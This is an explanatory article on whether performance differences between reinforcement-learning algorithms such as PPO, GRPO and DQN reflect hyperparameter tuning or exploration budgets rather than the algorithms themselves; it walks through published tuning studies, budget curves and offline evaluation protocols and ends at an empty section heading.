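# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning comparison is an artefact of hyperparameters or exploration budget

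## How reinforcement-learning algorithms are trained and compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a set of mathematics problems) and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Researchers have devised many algorithms that use reward to improve the agent's behaviour, and a paper that proposes a new one usually compares it with older ones on shared tasks. A standing objection to such comparisons is that the losing algorithm may have run with unsuitable settings or had too few attempts to find any reward. In either case, its low score is weak evidence about the algorithm itself. Both explanations can be tested, and the tests depend on how a training run works.

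### One training run

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In current work it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and training changes the network's weights. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task under the current policy, such as a game played to its end or a language model's sampled answer to a question. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point onward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor such as 0.99 per step of delay. A language model that answers a mathematics question often receives a single reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

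Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trained agents on Atari video games with a loop typical of the field. The current policy plays 128 steps in each of eight parallel copies of the game, producing a batch of 1,024 steps. For each action, the algorithm estimates whether the result was better or worse than expected. It then passes over the batch three times, adjusting the policy's weights to make the better actions more likely, before discarding the batch and collecting a new one with the updated policy. Training stops after ten million steps, or nearly ten thousand rounds of the loop.

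Training involves several random choices, including the network's initial weights and every action the policy samples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. Runs with identical settings but different seeds show how much scores vary by chance.

The loop above is online training, because the policy under training generates its own experience. In offline training, the experience is a fixed dataset. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, compares the two using a simple method that trains a model on correct sampled answers. The offline version sampled answers from the initial model, and the online version sampled them from the current model. The two performed about equally early in training, but the online version later did clearly better on both benchmarks. This makes sense, since the current model at first produces much the same answers as the initial one.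 Online methods also differ in how long they keep their data. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates on-policy algorithms, which use a batch for a few passes and then discard it, from off-policy ones, which store experience from many past policies and sample it repeatedly.

### Exploration and sparse reward

An online agent has to divide its attempts between exploitation (taking the actions that look best so far) and exploration (trying others in case they are better). The division matters most when reward is sparse, meaning that most rollouts earn none, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce until some rollout succeeds.

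The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Schulman and colleagues report average final scores of 0.0, 0.3 and 42.0 points for three algorithms on this game, and zero for all three on *Venture*, another game in the set. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) attributed such failures to weak exploration. When they started training from positions saved during human play, scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* were substantially higher than those of earlier learning methods.

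### DQN, PPO and GRPO

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, short for deep Q-network. Its network predicts the return from each action, and the greedy action is the one with the highest prediction. DQN explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability epsilon and the greedy action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the rest of a ten-million-frame run. DQN is off-policy. It keeps the most recent million frames in a replay memory and trains on random samples from them, so a single rewarding step can contribute to many updates.

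Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm behind the Atari loop described earlier, and it adjusts the action probabilities directly. A second network, the value model, predicts the return to expect from each situation. The advantage A of an action is, roughly, the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction. Because a large update on one batch can ruin a policy, PPO limits what an update can gain. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

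min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took some action with probability 0.10. If the action's advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. (This ε is unrelated to the epsilon in DQN.) The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping removes the incentive for a bigger change but does not forbid one. To encourage exploration, PPO can add an entropy bonus to the objective. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, so the bonus favours policies that stay somewhat random.

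Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* and has become the workhorse for training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. It keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value model, which for a language model tends to be a second network about as large as the first. In its place, the policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expectation. An answer with reward r_i receives the advantage

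A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

In a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, so the update raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the other three. This variance calculation divides by the group size G, as Bay and Yearick (2026) do in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Dividing by G − 1 instead gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, which have the same signs but make the step slightly smaller.

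Bay and Yearick also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the strength of the update on a question equals the standard deviation of those rewards. It is 0.433 in the example and would be 0.5 with two correct answers out of four. It is zero when all four answers earn the same reward, which is called a zero-variance group.

### What the hyperparameters act on

All three algorithms need hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Sorting hyperparameters by the part of the process they affect helps when the dispute is whether an algorithm found too little reward or made poor use of what it found.

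| Mainly governs | Hyperparameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Epsilon (DQN) | More random actions |
| Exploration | Entropy coefficient (PPO) | A more random policy |
| Exploration | Sampling temperature (language models) | More varied answers |
| Exploration | Rollouts per prompt (GRPO) | More attempts at each question |
| Learning | Learning rate | Larger steps in the weights |
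| Learning | Clipping range | More change per batch before the incentive stops |
| Learning | Network size | More capacity to represent a policy |
| Both | Batch size | More experience per update, and a less noisy update |

Published values for these settings vary widely. Schulman and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a coefficient of 0.01 on Atari and left it out on simulated robots. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) gives the usual description of the coefficient's effect, which is that the agent explores more when it is larger. Temperature has a similar role in a language model, where it flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the model draws each next piece of text. GRPO depends on temperature more than most algorithms do, because a group of near-identical answers yields almost no advantage signal. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers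 for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) calls changing the temperature the standard remedy. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training a reasoning model, used a temperature of 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning but cut it to 0.7 in the second, where higher values made the text incoherent.

The clipping range in the same first stage was 10, fifty times the 0.2 that Schulman and colleagues had settled on for PPO. DeepSeek found that low values cut off the learning signal from many tokens (the pieces of text that the model generates), while high values risked instability. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per prompt and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Bay and Yearick observe that this number is often set by convention.

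In PPO and GRPO, batch size is both a hyperparameter and part of the exploration budget, because the batch is the experience that the policy has just collected. Each step in *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 rollouts. A larger batch gives the policy more chances to find a reward before its next update and also reduces the noise in that update. In DQN, batch size is the number of stored steps that the algorithm draws from the replay memory for each update (32 in the original work), and it has no direct effect on how much experience the agent collects.

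The word "mainly" appears in the table because the categories overlap. For example, a learning rate so high that the policy settles on one action within a few updates will end exploration as surely as a zero entropy coefficient would.

### A published comparison and what it leaves out

The PPO paper is also a fairly typical example of how the field compares algorithms. Schulman and colleagues first trained each variant of their method on seven simulated-robot tasks, with three seeds per task and one million steps per run. They scored each run by its average return over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, and averaged each variant's 21 scores. They then compared PPO with other algorithms. For the robot tasks they plotted learning curves (return against training steps), and for 49 Atari games they gave a table of final scores and a count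 of the games each algorithm won.

The number of games an algorithm wins depends on how games are scored. By average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. Both counts are correct, but a paper that reported only one would have named a clear winner without showing readers that the other measure reversed the result. The stopping point can also affect the ranking, because a table reports results from one point in training and the learning curves may cross soon after.

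Comparisons also depend on how scores are summarised. In the robot experiments, the variant with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39 across seven tasks, worse than random play, but the authors attribute the negative average to one task. Mnih and colleagues report both DQN's average score and its best single episode for each game. On *Q\*bert* these are 1,952 and 4,500, so comparing one algorithm's average with another's best episode can mislead.

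Three seeds is also a small number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical hyperparameters and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. Many papers of the period used five seeds or fewer. Choosing which seeds to report can also bias the results, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns. The more runs a researcher has to pick from, the more likely one is to look good by luck.

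Hyperparameter choices can also change which method ranks higher. In the robot experiments, clipping scored 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and its closest competitor, a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, scored 0.74 at its best setting. With ε at 0.3, clipping scored only 0.70, so testing only that value would have reversed the ranking. The paper reports all the settings tried for these variants, which many papers don't do. For the rival algorithms, it reports only that the implementations were tuned, not how many configurations were tried or how the best one was chosen. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running such experiments, lists the handling of hyperparameters among the requirements for a sound comparison, along with variation between runs, the choice of baselines and experimenter bias.

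Some scores in the Atari table are hard to interpret for another reason. On *Freeway*, PPO averages 32.5 points, while ACER and a third algorithm, A2C, both average 0.0. On *Enduro*, PPO averages 758.3 and the other two again average 0.0. A zero might mean that the agent never encountered a reward, that it encountered some but failed to learn from them, or that it would have done well with another configuration, and we can't tell which from the final score alone.

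This problem has more recently affected comparisons of PPO with GRPO on language models. PPO's hyperparameter λ sets how far its advantage estimates rely on the value model's predictions rather than on the rewards received. Most open-source code sets it to 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems with λ at 0.95, but nearly matched it with λ at 1.0. Other groups have since obtained the opposite ranking. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Logic-RL project ran PPO with λ at 1.0 and found it significantly better than GRPO, which came last of the three algorithms tested. Logic-RL trained on a single dataset of logic puzzles, so the task may account for part of the disagreement.

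## The objection that a result comes from the hyperparameters

Suppose a paper reports that algorithm A outscored algorithm B. Someone who blames the hyperparameters for the difference is making an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scores depend strongly on hyperparameters.
2. A and B did not have a comparable chance to do well.
3. The difference is no larger than tuning could produce.
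4. So the difference does not show that A is the better algorithm.

If the objection holds, the experiment gives no good reason to prefer A, but B may still prove worse than A once somebody tunes it well.

To show that scores are sensitive, an objector needs results for the same algorithm at several configurations, on the task in question or one much like it. To show that the algorithms had an unequal chance, the objector needs the paper's account of which settings each algorithm used, who chose them, for what task and after how many tries. The premise about the size of the difference is harder to establish. It depends on B's headroom, the gap between its reported score and the score it would reach with a good configuration, and evidence that bad settings can ruin B doesn't show how large that gap is. A may have headroom too, so if A scored 800 and B scored 600, the premise holds only if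 good tuning would add at least 200 points more to B than to A.

### How much the settings matter

Three studies from 2017 to 2020 gave the objection much of its force. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested PPO and three other algorithms on simulated robots. They trained each agent for two million steps, used five seeds per configuration, and changed one setting at a time from its default. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO averaged 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. PPO's predecessor TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which limits each update with an explicit constraint, averaged 2,828 with the smaller network and 2,909 with the larger one. The choice of network therefore determined whether the two algorithms appeared nearly equal or TRPO appeared far better.

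Henderson and colleagues also found a likely reason for the collapse. With the large network, the average PPO update moved the policy more than 30 times as far, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). A lower learning rate or a different clipping range might have compensated for this. Because the study changed only one setting at a time, the score of 61 is weak evidence of how well PPO can perform with a large network.

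Sensitivity to hyperparameters did not account for every large gap in the same experiments. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the off-policy algorithm DDPG averaged 4,198 with its default networks and PPO averaged 2,201. The best single change to PPO's networks, a different activation function, raised its score to 2,971, still 1,227 points behind DDPG. Several changes together might have raised it further, and DDPG's average had a standard error of about 600.

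Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked at why PPO outscores TRPO. The standard PPO code contains nine additions that the PPO paper omits or barely describes, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. TRPO's code lacked them. They ran both algorithms with and without the additions and trained at least 80 agents for each average.

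| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison sets PPO with the additions against TRPO without them, and PPO wins by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the additions, PPO's lead shrinks to 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and PPO trails by 224 on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions produced most of PPO's advantage. The reversal on Humanoid is less secure than it looks, because they searched over which additions to use for TRPO but took the set in the standard code for PPO. A defender of PPO could therefore object that the reversal comes from TRPO's wider search.

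In the largest of the three studies, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues wrote a single program with more than 50 design choices as options and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks. When they sampled every option at random, the agents learned little or nothing, probably because one setting of the wrong scale can prevent learning. They therefore varied related options together in groups and held the rest close to PPO's defaults. They included the learning rate in every group because they suspected that it interacts with many other settings. They warn that varying one setting while fixing those that interact with it can mislead, and this applies to the design that Henderson and colleagues used. Papers rarely report some of the influential choices. For example, starting the policy network with smaller weights in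 its last layer raised scores on Humanoid by 66%.

Later work has mostly supported these findings. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) concludes from several such studies that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematical properties. The paper cites a 2024 evaluation in which hyperparameters changed the ranking of algorithms.

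### How a comparison can be unequal

General sensitivity to hyperparameters doesn't show that a particular comparison was unequal. A comparison can be unequal in at least four ways, and each requires a different rerun.

The best-known form of this objection is that the baseline was not tuned. A paper tunes its own method, A, on the tasks but runs the baseline, B, with the defaults from a public code library, which may have been chosen for other tasks. Patterson and colleagues warn that defaults are not necessarily appropriate and "certainly not always fair". The remedy is to tune B on the same tasks.

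Shared settings can also favour one method, even though they look fairer. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a new way of computing advantages with PPO, GRPO and two other methods at one fixed learning rate, and the new method comes first on all four benchmarks. Fixing the rate isolates the component under study. But the shared rate may have been too high for the other methods, because their updates were noisier and noisier updates generally need a lower learning rate. A researcher could test this by comparing the methods again with each at its own best rate.

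A third possibility is that B was tuned, but over too narrow a range. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns a model of a game and trains its policy largely inside that model. The paper mainly emphasised how much SimPLe learned from only 100,000 interactions with the real game. One baseline was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The paper tuned two of Rainbow's settings, trying two values for one and three for the other, and chose the highest value tried for each. Patterson and colleagues advise widening a range when the best value lies on its edge. The search also used a single game, *Pong*, and ran for a million interactions, ten times as many as the main comparison allowed.

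That mismatch matters for the last kind of inequality, a training budget too short for B. Castro lists Atari experiments that run from 400,000 frames to 200 million. A short run favours algorithms that learn quickly, and it can also make a sensible setting a bad one. Rainbow's usual configuration collects 20,000 steps of experience before it starts to learn. That delay is negligible in a run of 50 million steps but takes up a fifth of a run of 100,000. Longer runs, or settings chosen for the short run, would test whether this explains B's loss.

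Seed noise and differences in code can also look like bad tuning. Seed noise is the chance variation between runs described earlier, and repeating both configurations with new seeds will expose it without any change to the hyperparameters. Differences in code can have a large effect. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from three code libraries with the same hyperparameters, and its average on HalfCheetah was 1,939, 834 or 205 depending on the library. Running the same configuration in a different library tests for this. Code and hyperparameters aren't sharply separated, since the additions that Engstrom and colleagues studied become hyperparameters when a program offers them as options. But a hyperparameter sweep of B can only cover settings that B's code contains.

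### Why "artefact" depends on the claim

An algorithm's score depends on its configuration, the task and the amount of training, but claims about algorithms usually include only some of these conditions. A difference between algorithms' scores is a hyperparameter artefact if it would vanish or reverse when each algorithm had suitable hyperparameters, and the claim omits the configurations used.

The same result can therefore establish a narrow claim but be an artefact when used to support a broader one. For example, "A beats B within 100,000 steps" can be true while "A beats B" is false, because B may overtake A later. In the Hopper experiments, TRPO beats PPO with a large network and otherwise default settings, but this doesn't show that TRPO is better on Hopper, since PPO does about as well with a small network.

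An author can nearly always defend a result by adding conditions, but some conditions are more useful than others. A limit of 100,000 steps matters to someone whose robot wears out. A comparison at default settings is useful to a practitioner who lacks the time or compute to tune, and B's need for tuning is a real disadvantage in that case. Probably few people need to know which algorithm wins with a network of 400 and 300 units when both could be run with a smaller one.

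Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, build one condition, the time available for tuning, into a formal definition. Let p be the conclusion "A is better". A way of drawing conclusions is safe for a time budget t if

¬(◇ₜ𝓑p ∧ ◇ₜ𝓑¬p),

where 𝓑 means "we conclude that" and ◇ₜ means "someone could reliably bring it about within an expected time t". If a person could reach p by searching one set of hyperparameters and not-p by searching another, both within the budget, then neither conclusion counts as knowledge.

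In their main example, from image classification, Cooper and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which plain gradient descent beat the optimiser Adam. The original search tuned only Adam's learning rate. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned a constant in Adam's update rule, the two optimisers did equally well. The confidence intervals did not show that the result depended on the search space, because they measured only the variation between runs within one space.

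### Making the objection testable

The objection that method B lost to method A because B was badly tuned can't be refuted as it stands, since there is always another configuration to try. It becomes testable when the objector names the hyperparameters to vary and their ranges, and predicts that some configuration within those ranges will make B match A. The prediction should also specify the tasks, the training budget and how close counts as a match. If the search finds such a configuration, the claim that A outperforms B has to be qualified. If a thorough search finds none, the objection fails for those ranges, and the objector has to give a reason for searching elsewhere.

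In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argued that replaying stored experience should work at least as well as training on a learned model's imitation of it, so Rainbow should not have lost to SimPLe. They changed three of Rainbow's settings so that it learned after every step instead of every fourth, began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and added up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before relying on its own predictions. On the same 26 games, the new configuration matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000, its median was about 25% higher, and it beat SimPLe on 17 games.

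In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) made the narrower prediction that SimPLe's advantage came from the number of updates it made per interaction with the game. Rainbow normally makes one update for every four interactions, and Kielak raised this to eight updates for every interaction. The modified Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games, and the modified Rainbow beat the version tuned for the SimPLe paper on all 26. Kielak also shortened the exploration schedule and changed two other settings to suit the short run, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra updates. Both critics compared their results with SimPLe's published scores without retuning SimPLe. Their results are strong evidence that the original gap over Rainbow was an artefact, but weaker evidence that Rainbow is the better method.

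Predictions of this kind can also fail. In their comparison of six objectives for updating a policy, Andrychowicz and colleagues considered whether random sampling had favoured PPO's objective because that objective is less sensitive to its settings. They therefore compared the objectives using the best values of each one's main hyperparameters. PPO's still led on the two hardest tasks, Humanoid and Ant, and was among the best on the other three. A critic could reply that the remaining settings stayed close to PPO's defaults. This is a fair point, but testing it would require a new search space and a new prediction.

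The search space shouldn't be so wide that the prediction becomes trivial. Adam divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes plus a constant, which is normally tiny. Cooper and colleagues raised the constant until performance began to fall, and ended up searching between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². A constant that large so outweighs the running measure that Adam behaves almost exactly like gradient descent with momentum, one of the methods it was being compared with. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping from PPO by setting the clipping range to 10³², so a sweep that allowed such values would include an algorithm without PPO's defining feature. An objector who needs such values has shown that two names can cover the same algorithm, but not that B as people use it was badly tuned.

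### Who should pay for the search

There is a good case that whoever proposes A should tune B, since they are making the claim, have working code for both algorithms, and gain if B does badly. Henderson and colleagues ask researchers to search until a baseline at least matches its originally reported performance. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) similarly uses published settings for its baselines where they exist, and tunes them itself where there are none or where they fail to reproduce the original scores. In most of its experiments, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) instead keeps each baseline's published settings for both the baseline and the modified version, and tunes only the two settings that the modification adds. The inherited settings probably suit the baseline better, since researchers chose them for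 it, but only the modified version gets any new tuning.

Authors can't be responsible for every configuration that a critic might imagine, though. Answering a one-sentence objection may take thousands of runs, so if authors had to meet every such demand, a critic could block any result with almost no effort. The work of Cooper and colleagues suggests that honest researchers need not match the effort of someone trying to mislead them. They prove that a cautious form of random search can protect a conclusion against an opponent with time t, using computation that grows only with the square root of t, provided there is a limit on how far the choice of search distribution can shift the configurations tried. Because the method is cautious, it often reaches no verdict. In a relaxed version with 200 runs per optimiser, 79% of the resamples supported the conclusion that gradient descent does not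 beat Adam, which was enough for a 75% threshold but not for an 80% one.

Authors can reasonably be expected to tune the baseline over a documented range on the tasks they report, and anyone who wants more tuning can be expected to name the settings and say why they should matter. Who runs the extra test can depend on how much computation it needs. Kielak's modified Rainbow finished its 100,000 interactions within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks, so the critic in that dispute could easily run the test. When the baseline is a large language model, an outside critic may be unable to run the search. A specific, well-argued prediction is then a good reason for the authors to run it themselves.

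## Sweeps and performance at a given tuning budget

A sweep is a set of training runs that tries many configurations of one algorithm. Its tuning budget is the number of configurations it tries, although some papers count compute or evaluation episodes instead. Once an objector has named the hyperparameters and their ranges, a sweep can show whether some configuration of B matches A, but the result depends on how many configurations of B the researcher tried, how they chose them and how noisy each score was.

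### Grid, random and model-based search

Grid search takes a few values of each hyperparameter and runs every combination. It is easy to describe in a paper, but each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, note that seven hyperparameters with three values each require 2,187 runs. A grid also reuses the same few values, so a three-by-three grid over learning rate and one other hyperparameter takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates.

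Random search draws each configuration independently from a stated distribution, so nine runs test nine learning rates and nine values of every other hyperparameter. This helps when only a few hyperparameters matter and nobody knows in advance which ones. Eimer and colleagues found that, for PPO, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, but these differed between tasks. They were the learning rate on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), the clipping range on Pendulum, and λ on a set of grid mazes.

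Model-based search uses the results so far to choose the next configuration. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), for example, models where the better and worse configurations lie and steers later trials towards the better region. Other methods, such as DEHB, save compute by giving many configurations a short run and continuing only the most promising.

Automated search can take far fewer runs than tuning by hand. The hand-tuned settings for IDAAC, an algorithm for the Procgen video games, took 810 runs to find. Eimer and colleagues gave the automated search method DEHB 64 runs on three of those games, and its settings had an average rank of 1.0 on fresh seeds, against 1.3 for the hand-tuned ones. With 16 runs, the average ranks were 1.7 for DEHB and 2 for the hand-tuned settings. Random search did worse than the hand-tuned settings at both budgets. Three games is a small sample, but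 the result weakens the argument that tuning a baseline properly would take too much compute.

### The expected best score after b trials

Most papers report the best score their search found. That score can only rise as the search continues, so comparing the best of 30 configurations with the best of three partly compares budgets. In *Show Your Work*, a paper on language processing, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed instead plotting the expected best score from b trials, for every b up to the number run. The curve needs no extra training. They also used such curves to estimate from published scores how much tuning had gone into them, and in one case estimated about 18 GPU-days that the original paper had not reported.

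The calculation is short. Suppose random search has tried N configurations, and sort their scores so that v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍N₎. Now imagine a researcher who can afford only b trials, and treat each trial as a random draw, with replacement, from the N results. One draw lands among the lowest i results with probability i/N. The best of b draws lands there only if every draw does, which has probability (i/N)ᵇ. Subtracting the probability that the best draw lands among the lowest i − 1 results leaves the probability that the best draw is result i itself. Weighting each score by that probability gives

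expected best after b trials = Σᵢ v₍ᵢ₎ [ (i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ ].

Suppose algorithm A scores 0, 0, 0 and 100 over four configurations, and algorithm B scores 50 with all of them. Only the top result contributes for A, so its formula reduces to 100 × [1 − (3/4)ᵇ].

| Trials | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 50 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 50 |

B is ahead after one or two trials, and A is ahead from the third. A paper that reported only best scores would show A winning by 100 to 50. That ranking is right for anyone with time to search, but someone who can train only one or two agents would do better with B.

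The formula assumes that configurations are drawn with replacement, so the same one can be drawn twice, whereas a real researcher would have used the second trial to test a new one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. One way to remove the bias is to average the best score over every set of b different configurations. For A this gives 25, 50 and 75 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so A matches B at the second trial. The unbiased version isn't clearly better, though, because a later comparison by Dodge and colleagues found that the original estimator had a lower mean squared error and led to fewer wrong conclusions.

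With four results, the choice of estimator matters less than the small sample, because A's whole curve depends on one success. If a quarter of A's possible configurations work, a new sweep of four would find none of them almost a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32), and A would look worthless at every budget.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution, which isn't true of TPE or DEHB because each trial depends on earlier results. For those methods a researcher has to repeat the whole search several times and average the best score after b trials, which takes far more compute. The curve also doesn't extend past N, because the sweep contains no information about configurations better than the best it found.

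Finally, the curve depends on the search range as well as the algorithm. Suppose A's range were twice as large and the added half contained no working configurations. One configuration in eight would then succeed, A's expected best after three trials would drop to 33, and A would not overtake B until the sixth trial. An algorithm can therefore look hard to tune because someone chose its search range carelessly.

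### Budget curves in offline reinforcement learning

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) applies these curves to offline reinforcement learning. Researchers usually train offline because collecting experience in the real environment is expensive or dangerous, but the surest way to learn which trained policy is best is to run each one there. Papers that report the best of many configurations have often done this in simulation, without saying how many times. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore define the budget as the number of policies a researcher may run in the environment.

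They first reanalysed another group's published results. The table gives expected best scores on Hopper, the one-legged robot, for five of the seven algorithms. BC is behavioural cloning, which imitates the actions in the dataset. The others are offline reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | 1 policy | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 | Configurations tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – | – | – | 3 |
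| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | – | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – | – | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | – | – | 12 |

An ordinary results table would give CQL 2,832 and BC 2,179, a lead of 653 points. But CQL had 30 attempts and BC had three. With three attempts each, BC leads by 107. CQL's expected score passes BC's best somewhere between four and eight policies, and nobody knows what BC would have scored with eight. Similarly, CQL's lead over PLAS is 325 points on best scores but only 96 when both have 15 attempts. CRR and BREMEN swap places between four and eight. (Each row's value at its full budget equals the best score found, so these entries appear to average over sets of different configurations. The formula with replacement would give somewhat lower values.)

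The same thing happened on other robots. On Walker2d, CQL was ahead of PLAS only up to nine or ten policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran their own experiments on building energy management, stock trading and an industrial control benchmark, giving BC and two offline algorithms the same number of configurations. BC was again competitive when the budget was small. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether an equal number of trials is the right standard.

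These curves track only the best policy and don't account for the harm the others might do during testing. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits their method in areas such as driving and healthcare, where a policy that fails badly in testing may rule out the whole approach.

### When each evaluation is noisy

An expected-best curve is computed as if one evaluation were enough to establish how good a policy is. But a policy's return varies from episode to episode, and someone testing a real robot may see only a few episodes per policy. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol that includes this noise. It also defines an offline method as an algorithm plus a fixed sampling range for each hyperparameter, which stops researchers from quietly choosing new ranges for every dataset.

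The protocol starts by sampling configurations from the range, training a policy with each, and recording the returns of many episodes per policy. A simulation then picks eight of the policies at random and treats them as the arms of a bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each pull reveals the return of one recorded episode. An upper-confidence-bound rule selects which policy to pull next, favouring those that have done well or have hardly been tried. After each pull, the simulation records the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. Jackson and colleagues ran this simulation 500 times for each of ten algorithms on nine datasets, drawing from 20 trained policies each time.

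No algorithm was best across all datasets and budgets. ReBRAC was best at some budget on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment did not beat behavioural cloning at any budget on the datasets outside robot locomotion. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion.

Some curves also dipped, meaning that more testing led to a worse choice of policy. On one Hopper dataset, ReBRAC produced a cluster of what Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, whose returns were mediocre on average but occasionally very high. While the bandit is trying each policy for the first time, each new one may be a distractor that ranks first because of a lucky episode. An expected-best curve can't show this effect, because it never goes down as b increases.

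This protocol measures the budget in episodes, not training runs. All eight policies are trained before the bandit's first pull, so the curve doesn't show how much training they needed. The curve also can't rise above the expected performance of the best of eight policies, however many episodes the bandit gets.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied the protocol to their own planning method, BGP, on a maze with random teleports. From a grid of 60 configurations, the expected success rate was 65% after one evaluation episode, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. They point out that 65% already exceeds the tuned scores of three rival methods (53%, 42% and 39%). But 65% is an average, and the 95% interval after one episode runs from 12% to 88%, so an unlucky first choice could easily score below any of the three. The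 paper also gives each rival a single score rather than a curve, so we can't tell how quickly each reaches its best.

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more informative comparison. It plots curves for its method, LAVL, and the baseline HIQL on six datasets, with eight policies drawn from 24 and up to 200 evaluations. The paper concludes that LAVL produces a stronger set of candidate policies and that its lead doesn't come from extensive tuning. This kind of evidence directly addresses the objection that a method's lead is due to its tuning budget.

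### How large a sweep needs to be

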